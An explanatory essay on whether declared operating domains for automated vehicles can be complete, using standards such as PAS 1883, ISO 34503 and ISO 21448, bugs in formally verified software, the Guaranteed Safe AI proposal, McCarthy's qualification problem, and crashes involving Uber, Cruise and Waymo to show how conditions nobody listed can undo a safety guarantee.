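# Is the List of Operating Conditions Complete? Declared Operating Domains and the Conditions Nobody Listed

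## What is a declared operating domain, and what would make it complete?

An operating domain is the set of conditions under which the maker of an automated system declares it fit to operate. In driving, it is usually called the operational design domain (ODD). For example, slides by Shakeri (2024), of the German Aerospace Center, list the conditions for Mercedes-Benz's motorway system DRIVE PILOT as at least two lanes, no tunnels, visible lane markings and a speed of up to 60 km/h. The system asks the driver to take over in heavy rain, in heavy fog or at a construction site.

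Makers limit their claims in this way because no camera, radar or braking system works equally well everywhere, and no test programme covers every road in every weather. Driving automation is graded from level 0, where a human does everything, to level 5, where the system drives anywhere. Only level 5 has an unlimited domain, according to the international standard ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022).

Safety claims were tied to specific settings before self-driving cars existed. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) cites a defence standard that defines a safety case for "a given application in a given operating environment". A driverless car differs from earlier vehicles because no human operator keeps it within that environment. A pilot is supposed to judge the weather and avoid flying in extreme conditions, but a driverless car has to make that judgement itself. It also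 has to respond safely when an unforeseen event takes it out of its domain at short notice.

Regulators, insurers and buyers read the list of conditions to learn what the safety claim covers, and the vehicle checks its surroundings against the same list while driving. If the list leaves out a condition that matters, testers have no prompt to try it, and the vehicle's check cannot flag it either.

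### How engineers write the conditions down

Khastgir (2020) wrote *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*, known as PAS 1883, for the British Standards Institution (BSI). It set out a layout for lists of operating conditions and contributed to the international standard ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023). BSI withdrew the 2020 text in March 2025 and replaced it with *PAS 1883:2025* (2025), a guide to applying the ISO standard.

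Both taxonomies have the same three top-level groups: scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. Each group branches into narrower entries. Scenery, for example, includes the drivable area, which has a surface whose type is loose, segmented or uniform. Surface type is an attribute, a named feature of the surroundings together with the values it can take. Some values are numerical bands, such as Khastgir's thirteen for wind, from calm to hurricane force, and five for rain, from light (under 2.5 mm/h) to cloudburst (over 100 mm/h).

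He also prints the declaration for a real trial, the Capri project's off-road run at the Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park in London. The declaration is short enough to quote almost in full.

| Group | Main branches in PAS 1883 | What the Capri text allows |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Zones, drivable area, junctions, special structures, fixed and temporary road structures | Shared space; straight lines and curves; slopes and level ground; mirage, snow, standing water, wet road; cracks and swells; segmented or uniform surface |
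| Environmental conditions | Weather, particulates, illumination, connectivity | Wind up to 15 m/s; rain up to 10 mm/h; light and moderate snow; day, night, cloud, artificial light |
| Dynamic elements | Traffic, the vehicle itself | Vulnerable road users, animals, non-motorized agents |

A declaration can also link attributes. In another of Khastgir's samples, the vehicle may use motorways except when it rains. Such an exception is hard to record in a yes-or-no checklist, so he also gives a version in sentences.

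Some conditions of safe use can be listed outside the operating domain table. In *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF*, Conrad and Schildbach (2024) declare a nine-line operating domain for a trajectory planner on German motorways. Its conditions include no pedestrians or bicycles, temperatures between −20 and +50 °C, wind below force 8, road friction between 0.15 and 1.2, and speed limits up to 130 km/h. The requirement that the car have no trailer or roof rack appears separately, among the assumptions about the vehicle.

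*Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (Shakeri, 2024) defines an operating domain mathematically. It starts with attributes A₁, …, Aₙ, where each Aᵢ takes values from a set Dᵢ. Every situation that the attributes can describe is a tuple x = (a₁, …, aₙ) in D₁ × … × Dₙ. The declaration is a test, Spec, which returns true or false for each tuple, and the operating domain is the set of tuples for which Spec(x) is true. In Shakeri's example, the road type must equal "motorway", the attribute "pedestrian present" must be false, and the speed must stay below 60 km/h. In ODD monitoring, the vehicle measures the current tuple while driving and evaluates Spec on it.

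### From condition to harm

Attributes describe a place, its weather and the kinds of traffic in it, while engineers use scenarios to describe what happens there. In ISO's vocabulary, a scene is a snapshot of the surroundings, and a scenario is a sequence of scenes in which actions and events lead from one to the next. ASAM, an association of carmakers and their suppliers that is developing a machine-readable language for operating domains, uses behaviour to distinguish scenarios from domains. A T-junction with passenger cars is part of a domain, and it becomes a scenario once somebody specifies what the cars do.

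ISO 21448 covers scenarios that go wrong even though nothing has broken. Its subject is the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which ISO defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies. A functional insufficiency is a limitation of the specification or of performance that can contribute to hazardous behaviour. For example, the specification may omit an uncommon road sign, so that the vehicle cannot process it properly, or a sensor may perform poorly because its range is too short. Either kind of limitation can have no effect for a long time, until a condition in a scenario, called the triggering condition, activates it.

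Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, give an example of the whole chain. An automated car approaches a stopped vehicle. The vehicle looks unusual or the weather is bad, which is the triggering condition. The car's object detector misses obstacles too often, which is the functional insufficiency, and it now reports an empty lane. The car does not brake, which is hazardous behaviour, and the hazard is a possible collision. Because there is an obstacle in the lane, the failure to brake becomes a hazardous event. Harm follows unless somebody gets out of the way, for instance because the vehicle in front accelerates or changes lane. One missed camera frame would hardly matter, since the car can brake harder a moment later, but a long enough run of missed frames leaves too little distance to stop.

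Khastgir's taxonomy has several attributes for bad weather but none for a vehicle's unusual appearance. It classifies traffic only by density, volume, flow rate, type of agent and the presence of special vehicles such as ambulances. A feature that affects safety but is missing from the declared list is an omitted attribute.

### Known and unknown scenarios

SOTIF sorts scenarios into four classes by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. A stopped van in clear daylight is known and not hazardous if the developers have confirmed that the detector finds it. The same van in thick fog is known and hazardous if test drivers have watched the detector fail there. An oddly shaped vehicle that nobody has tested and that the detector would miss is unknown and hazardous. Many other untested shapes would cause no trouble, so they are unknown and not hazardous.

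The aim is to shrink the two hazardous classes. For known hazardous scenarios, engineers can improve the detector or restrict the function, for example by excluding thick fog from the operating domain. They first have to find the unknown ones. According to Czarnecki and Kuwajima, one clause of the standard covers evaluating known unsafe scenarios, another covers searching for unknown ones, and a third covers continuing that search after release.

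Koopman and Widen describe the method as reducing unknown hazardous scenarios until no unreasonable risk remains, a threshold that developers set beforehand as acceptance criteria. They identify its main presumption as developers' ability to write a complete-enough specification before deployment. This is hard to check using the method itself, because engineers can count the known hazardous scenarios and track their decline, but they have no list of the unknown ones.

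An omitted attribute makes this worse because it hides many scenarios at once. Under ISO 34503, developers analyse the declared domain to create a set of test scenarios. If the domain has no attribute for the appearance of other vehicles, the procedure gives developers no reason to vary it, and every scenario that depends on appearance is likely to stay in the unknown classes. Restricting the function doesn't help either, because developers can only exclude conditions that the vocabulary names, such as thick fog.

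### What silence in a declaration means

The Capri text has no line for fog. Whether the vehicle may drive in it depends on a convention.

Under a permissive specification, an attribute that the declaration does not mention may take any value. In Shakeri's example, a system whose declaration does not mention road types may operate on all of them. A restrictive specification allows only what the declaration lists. In ASAM's example, a blank declaration allows everything in the vocabulary under the permissive setting and nothing under the restrictive one. ASAM recommends the restrictive setting in general, particularly for narrow domains. Khastgir adds that a declaration that names a category covers everything under it, so "curves" in the Capri text would cover every curve, however tight.

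The Capri vehicle may drive in dense fog under a permissive convention but not under a restrictive one. Under either convention, someone can look up the answer because the taxonomy includes fog.

A restrictive reading does not help the vehicle on the road when a condition has no entry in the vocabulary. If two situations differ only in a feature that no attribute records, they produce the same tuple x. Spec(x) has a single value, so the monitor must treat both situations alike. Switching from permissive to restrictive changes which tuples pass, but it cannot make the result depend on something that is not among the inputs. ASAM quotes a 2020 design study from MUSICC, a British project to catalogue driving scenarios, which argues that the restrictive reading also helps with missing conditions, because it clearly places them outside the domain, whereas a permissive reading leaves their status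 open. This argument has some merit as a rule for settling responsibility after an accident.

Taken literally, the restrictive rule would also exclude every street from the domain, because every street has features that no taxonomy names, such as the colour of its front doors, and the vehicle could never operate. To make the rule usable, someone would have to separate the unnamed features that matter from those that don't, which would mean naming them. Elsewhere in the same document, ASAM defines the restrictive setting more narrowly, as excluding attributes that the vocabulary contains but the declaration omits. This version is workable, but it does not cover conditions that the vocabulary leaves out.

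### Four kinds of gap

A value can be missing from an attribute that exists. Khastgir divides surfaces into loose (gravel, earth, sand), segmented (slabs, setts, cobblestones) and uniform (asphalt). Among the incidents that Koopman and Widen collect is a robotaxi that drove into a construction zone and got stuck in wet concrete. Surface type is plainly the attribute concerned, and concrete that has not set is not among its values. (A declaration that excluded road works would have covered the case by another route.)

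Sometimes a list includes every attribute and value, but nobody has examined a particular combination of them. The Capri text allows wind up to 15 m/s and rain up to 10 mm/h, but testing each alone doesn't show what the sensors do when gusts drive the rain sideways. Khastgir tells developers to consider such combinations, and his example is high rainfall with a strong breeze. This is difficult because there are so many combinations. His 13 wind bands, 5 rain bands plus dry weather, 3 levels of ambient light, 7 road types, and 7 surface conditions plus a clear road give 13,104 combinations, some of them physically impossible, without counting other road users.

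A list of operating conditions can omit an attribute entirely. Koopman and Widen mention a mass stranding of robotaxis whose reported cause was an overloaded mobile phone network. A concert had drawn a crowd to the area, although not to the street where the cars stopped. PAS 1883 covers connectivity by type of link, with signal strength and interference as optional details, but it has no entry for the number of other people using the network.

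Lastly, a condition can be on the list with its limit in the wrong place. Rain varies over seconds and over tens of metres, and Khastgir warns that the rate at the vehicle may be far higher than a rain gauge's one-minute average or the average over a radar cell. If a limit of 10 mm/h refers to such an average, the vehicle is allowed to drive in bursts of much heavier rain. A limit can also be written incorrectly. One sample declaration in PAS 1883 permits curves with a radius of curvature below "1/500 m", which literally means a radius of less than two millimetres. The intended limit was presumably a curvature below 1/500 per metre, which means a radius of more than 500 metres.

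A patient reviewer can find missing values, bad limits and unexamined combinations by working through the list and asking what other values each entry could take, whether its limits are right, and how it combines with other entries. Nothing on the list prompts the reviewer to ask about an attribute that is missing altogether, so that idea has to come from somewhere else.

### Complete against what?

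Engineers can call a declaration complete in a relative or an absolute sense. A declaration is relatively complete if it covers everything expressible in a given vocabulary. A program can check this by going through each attribute in the taxonomy and confirming that the declaration places it inside or outside the domain, with a sharp boundary. ASAM requires relative completeness of every declaration. In the same passage, it rejects absolute completeness because vehicles work in an open context where nobody can specify every aspect beforehand, and it adds that the list of attributes can never be exhaustive.

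A declaration can be complete relative to its vocabulary and still contain almost no information. In ASAM's scheme, the only mandatory items are a reference to a vocabulary and the choice between permissive and restrictive, so a declaration with nothing else in it passes. Under the permissive setting, it claims fitness for every entry in the vocabulary. ASAM notes that this would include lanes 1.5 metres wide, which a normal car is unlikely to manage. Test coverage is also limited by the vocabulary. ISO requires developers to compare their test scenarios with the declared domain, but a result of 100 per cent means only that the tests cover everything the vocabulary can express.

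Completeness about the world is a stronger claim, which can be stated precisely in Shakeri's notation. A list of attributes is complete in this sense if, whenever two real situations produce the same tuple, the vehicle either handles both safely or fails in both. The list can therefore leave out features that don't affect safety, such as the front doors.

This second kind of completeness also depends on the vehicle. Shakeri imagines a design whose sensors keep working in smoke, so its declaration can leave smoke out. A car that relies only on cameras would have to include it. A general taxonomy therefore cannot determine whether a list is complete for every vehicle, and changing a vehicle's sensors can make a complete list incomplete.

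Air temperature shows how the two notions can differ. In 2020 Khastgir mentioned it only in a note, alongside humidity, hail, freezing rain and solar flares, as something developers may take into account. In 2023 ISO gave it its own heading. A declaration with no temperature limit could therefore be complete against the 2020 taxonomy but incomplete against the 2023 one, even if the vehicle, the road and the winter weather had not changed.

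ISO concedes that in practice a definition "will not be exhaustive enough to cover all attributes or occurrences" of the place where a vehicle will drive. Its answer is a sharp boundary and a fallback manoeuvre for when the vehicle leaves its domain. But the manoeuvre cannot begin until an exit is detected, and a monitor that evaluates Spec can detect exits only along the attributes Spec includes.

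## How can a missing attribute undo a guarantee that was proved?

A safety proof, like an ODD monitor, cannot account for attributes that engineers left out. The proof applies to a model containing only the attributes they included, and it does not show that the model matches the road. The vehicle can therefore fail even if the proof has no errors.

### What has to hold outside the proof

Let w be a real situation and α(w) the tuple of attribute values that describes it. Shakeri builds such a map from a function that gives each attribute a value at a time t and a place (x, y). The map discards everything that the list of attributes omits. This could include the type of asphalt, which Shakeri says one standard might record and another might consider too fine a detail.

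A typical proof establishes that for every tuple x with Spec(x) true, the probability of failure in the model is at most some bound b. Passengers and pedestrians need the real probability of failure to be at most b in every real situation w with Spec(α(w)) true. To get from the first statement to the second, engineers need a transfer condition, which is that for every x in the domain, the bound holds in every real situation that α sends to x. The proof cannot establish this condition because real situations do not appear in it.

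If the list included every attribute that affects the result, engineers could check one real situation for each tuple of attribute values and extend the result to every other situation with the same tuple. When the list omits such an attribute, situations with the same tuple can still differ in that attribute, so a good result in one doesn't guarantee a good result in another.

### A hidden attribute in numbers

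Many requirements limit an average rate over a mixture of situations, which makes an omission harder to notice. Suppose that a detector must miss at most 1 pedestrian in 10,000 in one cell of its domain, say a dry city street in daylight. A few pedestrians wear bulky carnival costumes, and the list has no attribute for clothing. The detector misses 5% of people in costume and 0.005% of everyone else. If p is the share of people in costume, the average miss rate is

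r(p) = p × 5% + (1 − p) × 0.005%.

The table applies this to a million pedestrians, in an ordinary week and during carnival.

| | Ordinary week (p = 0.1%) | Carnival (p = 2%) |
|---|---|---|
| People in costume | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Missed among them | 50 | 1,000 |
| Everyone else | 999,000 | 980,000 |
| Missed among them | about 50 | 49 |
| Misses per 10,000 pedestrians | 0.9995 | 10.49 |

In an ordinary week the detector barely passes, since the average reaches the limit at a share of about 0.1001%. During carnival it misses about ten times as many people as the limit allows. The weather, the light and the street have not changed, so Spec(x) is still true and the monitor reports nothing. More test drives in ordinary weeks would only have confirmed the pass.

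The miss rate for people in costume was 500 times the limit even before carnival. A guarantee that limited the average miss rate over all pedestrians held until carnival changed the mixture of pedestrians, but a guarantee that limited the miss rate in each situation was never true.

Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, studied what happens to such a guarantee when conditions change. Their detector, which finds cars in lidar data, combines several separately trained networks and rejects a detection if the networks' outputs differ too much or their confidence is too low. A statistical method called Learn then Test is used to set the cut-off from recorded data so that, with a chosen probability, the average share of false detections among the accepted ones stays below a limit. The guarantee holds only for data distributed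 like the recordings, with the same mix of distances, weather and places.

They then applied cut-offs selected at near distance to far distance, and cut-offs selected in clear weather to rain. When they counted every frame as an independent observation, some cut-offs exceeded preset limits, both at far distance and in rain. But frames from the same drive resemble one another, so it is sounder to count whole recorded sequences. When they did, the two datasets were too small to show that any target limit was met, and no change of condition showed that a limit was broken. The evidence that the cut-offs fail to transfer is therefore suggestive at best.

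Patel and Jung also found that a common quality score, which measures how well the uncertainty values separate correct detections from wrong ones, did not fall in rain. A developer who watched only that score would have had no warning. Patel and Jung could run the comparison only because they could sort the recordings by distance and weather, which would be impossible for an attribute that nobody had thought of.

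A single limit can also average over manoeuvres that tolerate different amounts of noise. In *When and How Severely*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) added noise to the camera images of Alpamayo R1, a driving model with 10 billion parameters, and allowed its path error to grow by up to 15%. Over all clips, the error stayed within that 15% up to noise level 50. Four of the six well-sampled manoeuvre types tolerated level 70, the highest tested. Only nudging to the right, which needs centimetre precision, had a limit below the overall one, at level 30. That result would matter most for safety, but it rests on seven clips, and its confidence interval runs from 30 to 70.

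### Sixteen bugs in verified systems

The transfer condition is easier to examine in formally verified software, because a computer has checked every step of the proofs and the software's environment consists mostly of networks, disks and memory. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three such systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. Each system keeps copies of data on several servers, which follow a protocol to keep the copies consistent when messages are lost.

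The proofs rely on parts that nobody proved, including the specification, the verification tools, the operating system and the shim layer. The shim layer is a thin layer of code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk. Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs by reading code and running tests. Eleven were in the shim layer, two in specifications and three in verification tools. Nine of the shim-layer bugs made servers crash or hang.

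They found no protocol bugs in the verified systems in more than eight months of searching. In a year of bug reports from four unverified systems, they counted 12 protocol bugs. They warn against comparing totals, because the unverified systems are mature products with many more features. Still, the result suggests that verification worked well on the part it covered.

In one of Chapar's bugs, the algorithm assumed reliable delivery, but the servers exchanged updates over UDP, which can lose or duplicate messages. A duplicated old update could overwrite a newer one, so a user could see the reply to a message but not the message itself. Chapar's developers answered, correctly, that consistency is guaranteed if the communication properties in their model hold, but the real network did not have those properties.

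A crash in Verdi is closer to a case of an omitted attribute. If one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the leading server tried to list all the missing entries and ran out of stack memory, which a program uses to track unfinished function calls. A recovering server could bring down the others one after another this way. The function that overflowed the stack had been generated from verified code. The proof covered its logic, but the model had no variable for stack memory.

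Replicated systems usually ensure that a request takes effect only once, even if it arrives twice. IronFleet did this, but its specification did not require it. When Fonseca and colleagues switched off the protection by changing seven lines, the altered program still passed verification. The developers confirmed the omission but disputed that it was a bug. A build tool in the same project could also report success when the prover had crashed, even for a program that asserted a falsehood.

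Three research prototypes and 16 bugs are too few to estimate how often verified software fails. The location of the bugs is more informative, since they were concentrated in a few hundred lines where verified code meets the rest of the system. Fonseca and colleagues built a test kit for this boundary that duplicates and reorders messages and makes system calls fail. It detects 13 of the 16 bugs, including every shim-layer bug except the stack overflow. Its designers knew how networks and disks fail and could simulate those failures, but the overflow depended on stack space, which both the proof and the test kit left out.

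### Computing what the surroundings must do

Chapar's developers chose its assumption about the network themselves, and it was wrong. Engineers can instead compute what a component needs from its environment. *Assumption Generation for Software Component Verification* (Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer, 2002) describes a way to do this with model checking, in which a program explores every possible execution of a model. The method determines whether the component is safe in every environment, in none, or in exactly those that satisfy a generated assumption.

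In their example, a writer takes a lock, updates a shared variable and releases the lock. The writer and its environment must never update the variable at the same time. The program combines the models of the writer and the lock with an error state that represents a breach of this requirement, then works backwards from that state. If the component can reach the error by its own internal steps, the environment can no longer prevent it, so the program also treats the state where those steps begin as an error.

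No environment is safe if the starting state becomes an error, and every environment is safe if the component can never reach the error. Otherwise, the program collects the sequences of environment actions that avoid the error and excludes any that might lead to it. In the example, the resulting assumption is that the environment must hold the lock while it uses the variable.

This is the weakest assumption that makes the component safe, so it excludes no environment in which the component would be safe. Giannakopoulou and colleagues also suggest using it as a monitor during operation. A weakest assumption would be the ideal Spec for an operating domain, because it would admit every safe condition and no unsafe one.

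However, the assumption is ideal only within the model. The environment in the example has four actions: acquire the lock, release it, enter the section of code that uses the variable, and leave that section. A hardware fault that alters the variable in memory is none of these, so an environment with such a fault can satisfy the assumption and still corrupt the data.

In *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems*, Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues (2023) study how far an environment may deviate from one in which the system is known to be safe. They model the environment as states and actions that lead from one state to another. A deviation adds transitions to this model. The safe envelope consists of the largest sets of extra transitions under which the system still meets its safety requirement.

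Their main example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose design flaw caused fatal overdoses. In the model, a nurse types "x" for X-ray or "e" for electron mode, presses enter, waits for the message "beam ready" and presses "b" to fire. The requirement is that a component called the flattener must be in place whenever an X-ray beam fires. The machine meets this requirement if the nurse follows the routine, so ordinary verification finds no fault.

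The envelope also shows that the machine remains safe if the nurse repeatedly presses enter or the up arrow after choosing a mode. The Therac-25 tolerates fewer deviations than a related machine, the Therac-20, although both are safe under the normal routine. This difference exposes a serious software bug, and once Meira-Góes and colleagues fix it in the model, the two machines are equally robust.

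Even a small environment with five states and four actions has 5 × 4 × 5 = 100 possible transitions, and therefore 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of them to search. Meira-Góes and colleagues avoid checking every set by turning the task into a known problem in control theory. But they consider only transitions that connect existing states through existing actions. Such a model also records the order of actions without recording the time between them, so it cannot represent a hazard that depends on typing speed unless the modeller adds a state or action for it. The envelope is therefore complete only relative to the states and actions in the model.

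### Guaranteed safe AI and its world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending guarantees of this kind to AI systems in general, including very capable ones. In this scheme, a world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces either a proof that the system meets the specification or a bound on the probability of a breach. The proof or bound holds relative to the world model.

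They ask for a model that covers all potential future effects of the system and its environment that are relevant to the specification, though not for a complete model of the world. This is still a completeness requirement, and as with a list of operating conditions, someone has to decide what is relevant.

The paper grades world models from level 0 to level 5. Level 0 has no explicit model, and level 1 uses a trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect. Level 2 uses machine-learned causal models, and level 3 requires human experts to audit them fully. At level 4, a proof shows that the model is a sound abstraction of physical law, which means roughly that it allows for everything that is physically possible. Level 5 uses no world model and instead requires the specification to hold in all possible worlds.

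Level 5 would remove the problem of omitted attributes, but few useful requirements can hold in every possible world. Dalrymple and colleagues note that without a world model, a verifier can check only how outputs depend on inputs, while harm depends on what happens afterwards. Level 4 also has gaps. They point out that a perfect theory of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells.

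#### How the proposal treats error in the model

Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if a model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the system is proved to meet its specification in the model for n steps, then it meets the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A car that takes ten steps a second takes 36,000 in an hour. If ε is one in a million, the guaranteed probability is 96.5% for one hour but only 2.7% for a hundred hours. The true probabilities may be far higher, because the formula treats every error in the model as a possible breach.

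The formula is sound if ε is right, but omitted attributes also affect ε. In the carnival example, the share of people in costume rises twentyfold, so an estimate of the error caused by costumes would be far too low if it were based on data from ordinary weeks.

The proposal also allows for uncertainty that nobody can put a probability on. The world model may return a set of probability distributions instead of one, and the verifier must then check the specification against all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this for human behaviour because they doubt anyone could model people both accurately and intelligibly.

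For the pedestrian detector, this improves on a single average. A cautious modeller could state that the miss rate is between 0.005% and 5%, and the verifier would correctly reject a guarantee of 1 in 10,000. But the modeller has to know that something in the cell can raise the rate to 5%. Someone who has never thought of costumes might set the upper end at 0.008%, and the verifier would accept the guarantee. A range from 0 to 100% would cover every omission, but then no detector could receive a guarantee.

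#### Is the world too complex to model?

Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that no world model could be accurate enough by arguing that a model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee where knowledge is poor. This works for quantities that the modeller has named and is unsure about, but it covers an unnamed condition only if the stated range happens to be wide enough.

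They also argue that an AI system able to threaten humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. Even if this is true of such systems, it gives little reassurance about a car, which can kill someone without any plan. It also doesn't follow that developers would have such a model in a form they could audit.

Their most general reply is that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a strong reply, because once a premise such as "the network delivers every message" is written down, a tester can try to break it. But a formal model makes explicit only the assumptions its authors state. In the case of Verdi's stack overflow, nobody had stated that memory would suffice.

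The proposal is most convincing where engineers can restrict the surroundings, which they can do much less on city streets. Dalrymple and colleagues say that people have built adequate models by hand for aircraft controllers, and they suggest modest early targets, such as a machine that nobody can log into without the right credentials.

For self-driving cars, they add monitors that would check during operation whether the world model's assumptions still hold, and a backup system with weaker assumptions that would take over if they failed. They also want the system to watch for signs that the model is inaccurate. This goes beyond evaluating Spec, because a wrong prediction can reveal a condition that has no attribute. But a missed pedestrian may leave no such sign. If the model predicts an empty lane and the detector reports one, the prediction appears correct until the collision.

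### McCarthy's rowing boat

AI researchers met this difficulty long before anyone tried to certify a driverless car. John McCarthy, a founder of the field, called it the qualification problem. He wanted programs to reason logically about everyday actions, which seemed to require a rule for each action stating when it succeeds. One of his examples in *Circumscription* (1980) is crossing a river in a rowing boat, which needs intact oars and rowlocks that fit together. People can always think of more conditions than the rule includes, and a program that had to confirm them all could hardly ever conclude that the boat will cross.

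McCarthy's remedy, circumscription, lets a program assume that the only obstacles are those implied by the facts it has. The program concludes that the boat will cross the river, and withdraws that conclusion if it learns that an oar is missing. In ordinary mathematical proof, by contrast, adding premises never undoes a theorem. A permissive declaration resembles circumscription in that it permits driving regardless of any attribute it leaves out. Circumscription lets a program act sensibly on an incomplete list, but someone still has to notice the obstacles that the list omits.

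## Which failures came from conditions nobody had listed?

Makers of automated vehicles seldom publish their full lists of operating conditions, so outsiders have to infer what the designers considered from accident investigations and recall filings. Sorting failures by kind of gap is therefore partly a matter of judgement. In most of the cases below, the designers had provided for the condition, or for each part of it separately. Only a few failures depended on something that the designers' description of the world did not cover at all.

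### A pedestrian away from a crossing

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

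The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". Each time it switched, it discarded her earlier positions, which it needed to calculate that she was crossing. It therefore sometimes predicted that she would stay still and sometimes that she would move along a traffic lane.

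Uber's designers had provided for pedestrians and for stretches of road without crossings, but according to the NTSB, they had not considered pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. The Tempe crash therefore involved a combination of conditions they had not examined. This combination was easy to anticipate, since signs there directed pedestrians to use the crosswalk.

The omission was one cause among several. When the software did identify an emergency, it delayed braking for one second, which Uber had intended as a guard against false alarms. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the inattention of the safety driver, who was looking at her phone, and also criticised Uber's risk assessment.

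### A person under the car

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi braked, struck her and stopped with her underneath it. It then started moving again to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

Koopman (2024) reconstructs the sequence in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. Cruise had planned for the car to stay where it was after some types of collision and to pull out of traffic after others. The software wrongly classified this collision as a side impact, which called for pulling over. It had also stopped tracking the pedestrian, so its model of the surroundings included nobody who might be under the car. Koopman argues that a human driver who had just hit someone would find out where that person was before moving.

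This is close to a case of an omitted attribute. Khastgir's taxonomy classifies the road users around a vehicle but has no entry for a person beneath it. A taxi that has stopped after a minor side impact can have the same attribute values whether or not somebody is lying under it, but pulling over is safe only if nobody is. Still, if the taxi had classified the collision correctly, it would probably have stayed in place, so the missing attribute doesn't explain the whole failure.

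Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and estimated that a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its fleet had covered about 5 million miles without a driver by then, so driving experience alone would probably not have revealed the problem beforehand.

### A crowd on a footbridge

A clearer example of an omitted attribute comes from outside driving. London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge over the Thames, opened on 10 June 2000 and closed two days later because it swayed sideways so much under the crowds. Dallard, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2001) explain the cause in *The London Millennium Footbridge*.

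The designers had allowed for the weight of a crowd and for the vertical force of footsteps, as the British code required. But people also push slightly sideways with each step. Once a bridge begins to sway, walkers adjust to the movement, and their sideways push grows with the speed of the sway. This adds energy to the movement, while the bridge's natural damping removes it. Little happens until there are enough walkers to cancel the damping. For people spread evenly along a span, that number is

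N = 8πcfM / k,

where c is the damping ratio, f the frequency of the sway, M the mass that moves with it, and k the sideways force from one walker per unit of sideways speed. Dallard and colleagues measured k at about 300 newton-seconds per metre in tests with walking crowds. On the northern span, the sway grew sharply once there were about 160 people.

Every quantity in the formula except k describes the bridge, so engineers could calculate or measure it without a crowd. The code did not include k, so a designer could follow the code exactly, count the people correctly and still find no limit on their number from sideways sway. Fujino and colleagues had already described similar swaying on a Japanese footbridge in *Synchronization of Human Walking Observed during Lateral Vibration of a Congested Pedestrian Bridge* (1993).

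### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, told CBS News that it provides over half a million trips a week (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). On 20 December 2025, a power cut switched off traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped in the streets, adding to the congestion.

In a post about the outage that month, Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm before they proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road for an answer. Waymo had introduced these checks during its early deployment, when it ran fewer cars.

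Dark signals were therefore on Waymo's list. The difference that day was the number of other cars requesting help. Suppose 20 remote staff can each answer two requests a minute, or 40 in total. If the fleet sends 10 requests a minute, hardly any car waits. If a power cut raises this to 100 a minute for ten minutes, a backlog of 600 requests builds up, and the last car waits 15 minutes.

A list that describes the surroundings of one car would not include the length of that queue, and testing one car at a time would not reveal its effect. Robotaxis had been stranded earlier for a similar reason, when a whole fleet shared one overloaded phone network.

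This makes the outage the best candidate for an omitted attribute in Waymo's recent record. But any company with remote staff has to estimate how many requests they will receive, so Waymo may have considered the load and set its estimate too low. In that case, the failure came from an incorrect limit rather than an omitted attribute.

### Rules that worked separately

Waymo's failures around school buses began with a software change. American drivers must stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. Waymo described the fault to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

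Waymo had designed its cars to stop for school buses and also to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction to the bus, and the car drove on while the stop arm was still out. Waymo knew of 12 resulting citations and no collisions. It recalled 3,067 vehicles, all of which had received corrected software by 17 November 2025.

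This fits an unexamined combination, although the clash was between two software rules. School buses had not changed. The list of conditions could have stayed the same while an update made one of them dangerous, just as a change of sensors can make a complete list incomplete.

The clash may not have been the only cause. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA has since opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the remedy worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025. If investigators confirm this, either the correction was incomplete or the cars were also passing buses for another reason.

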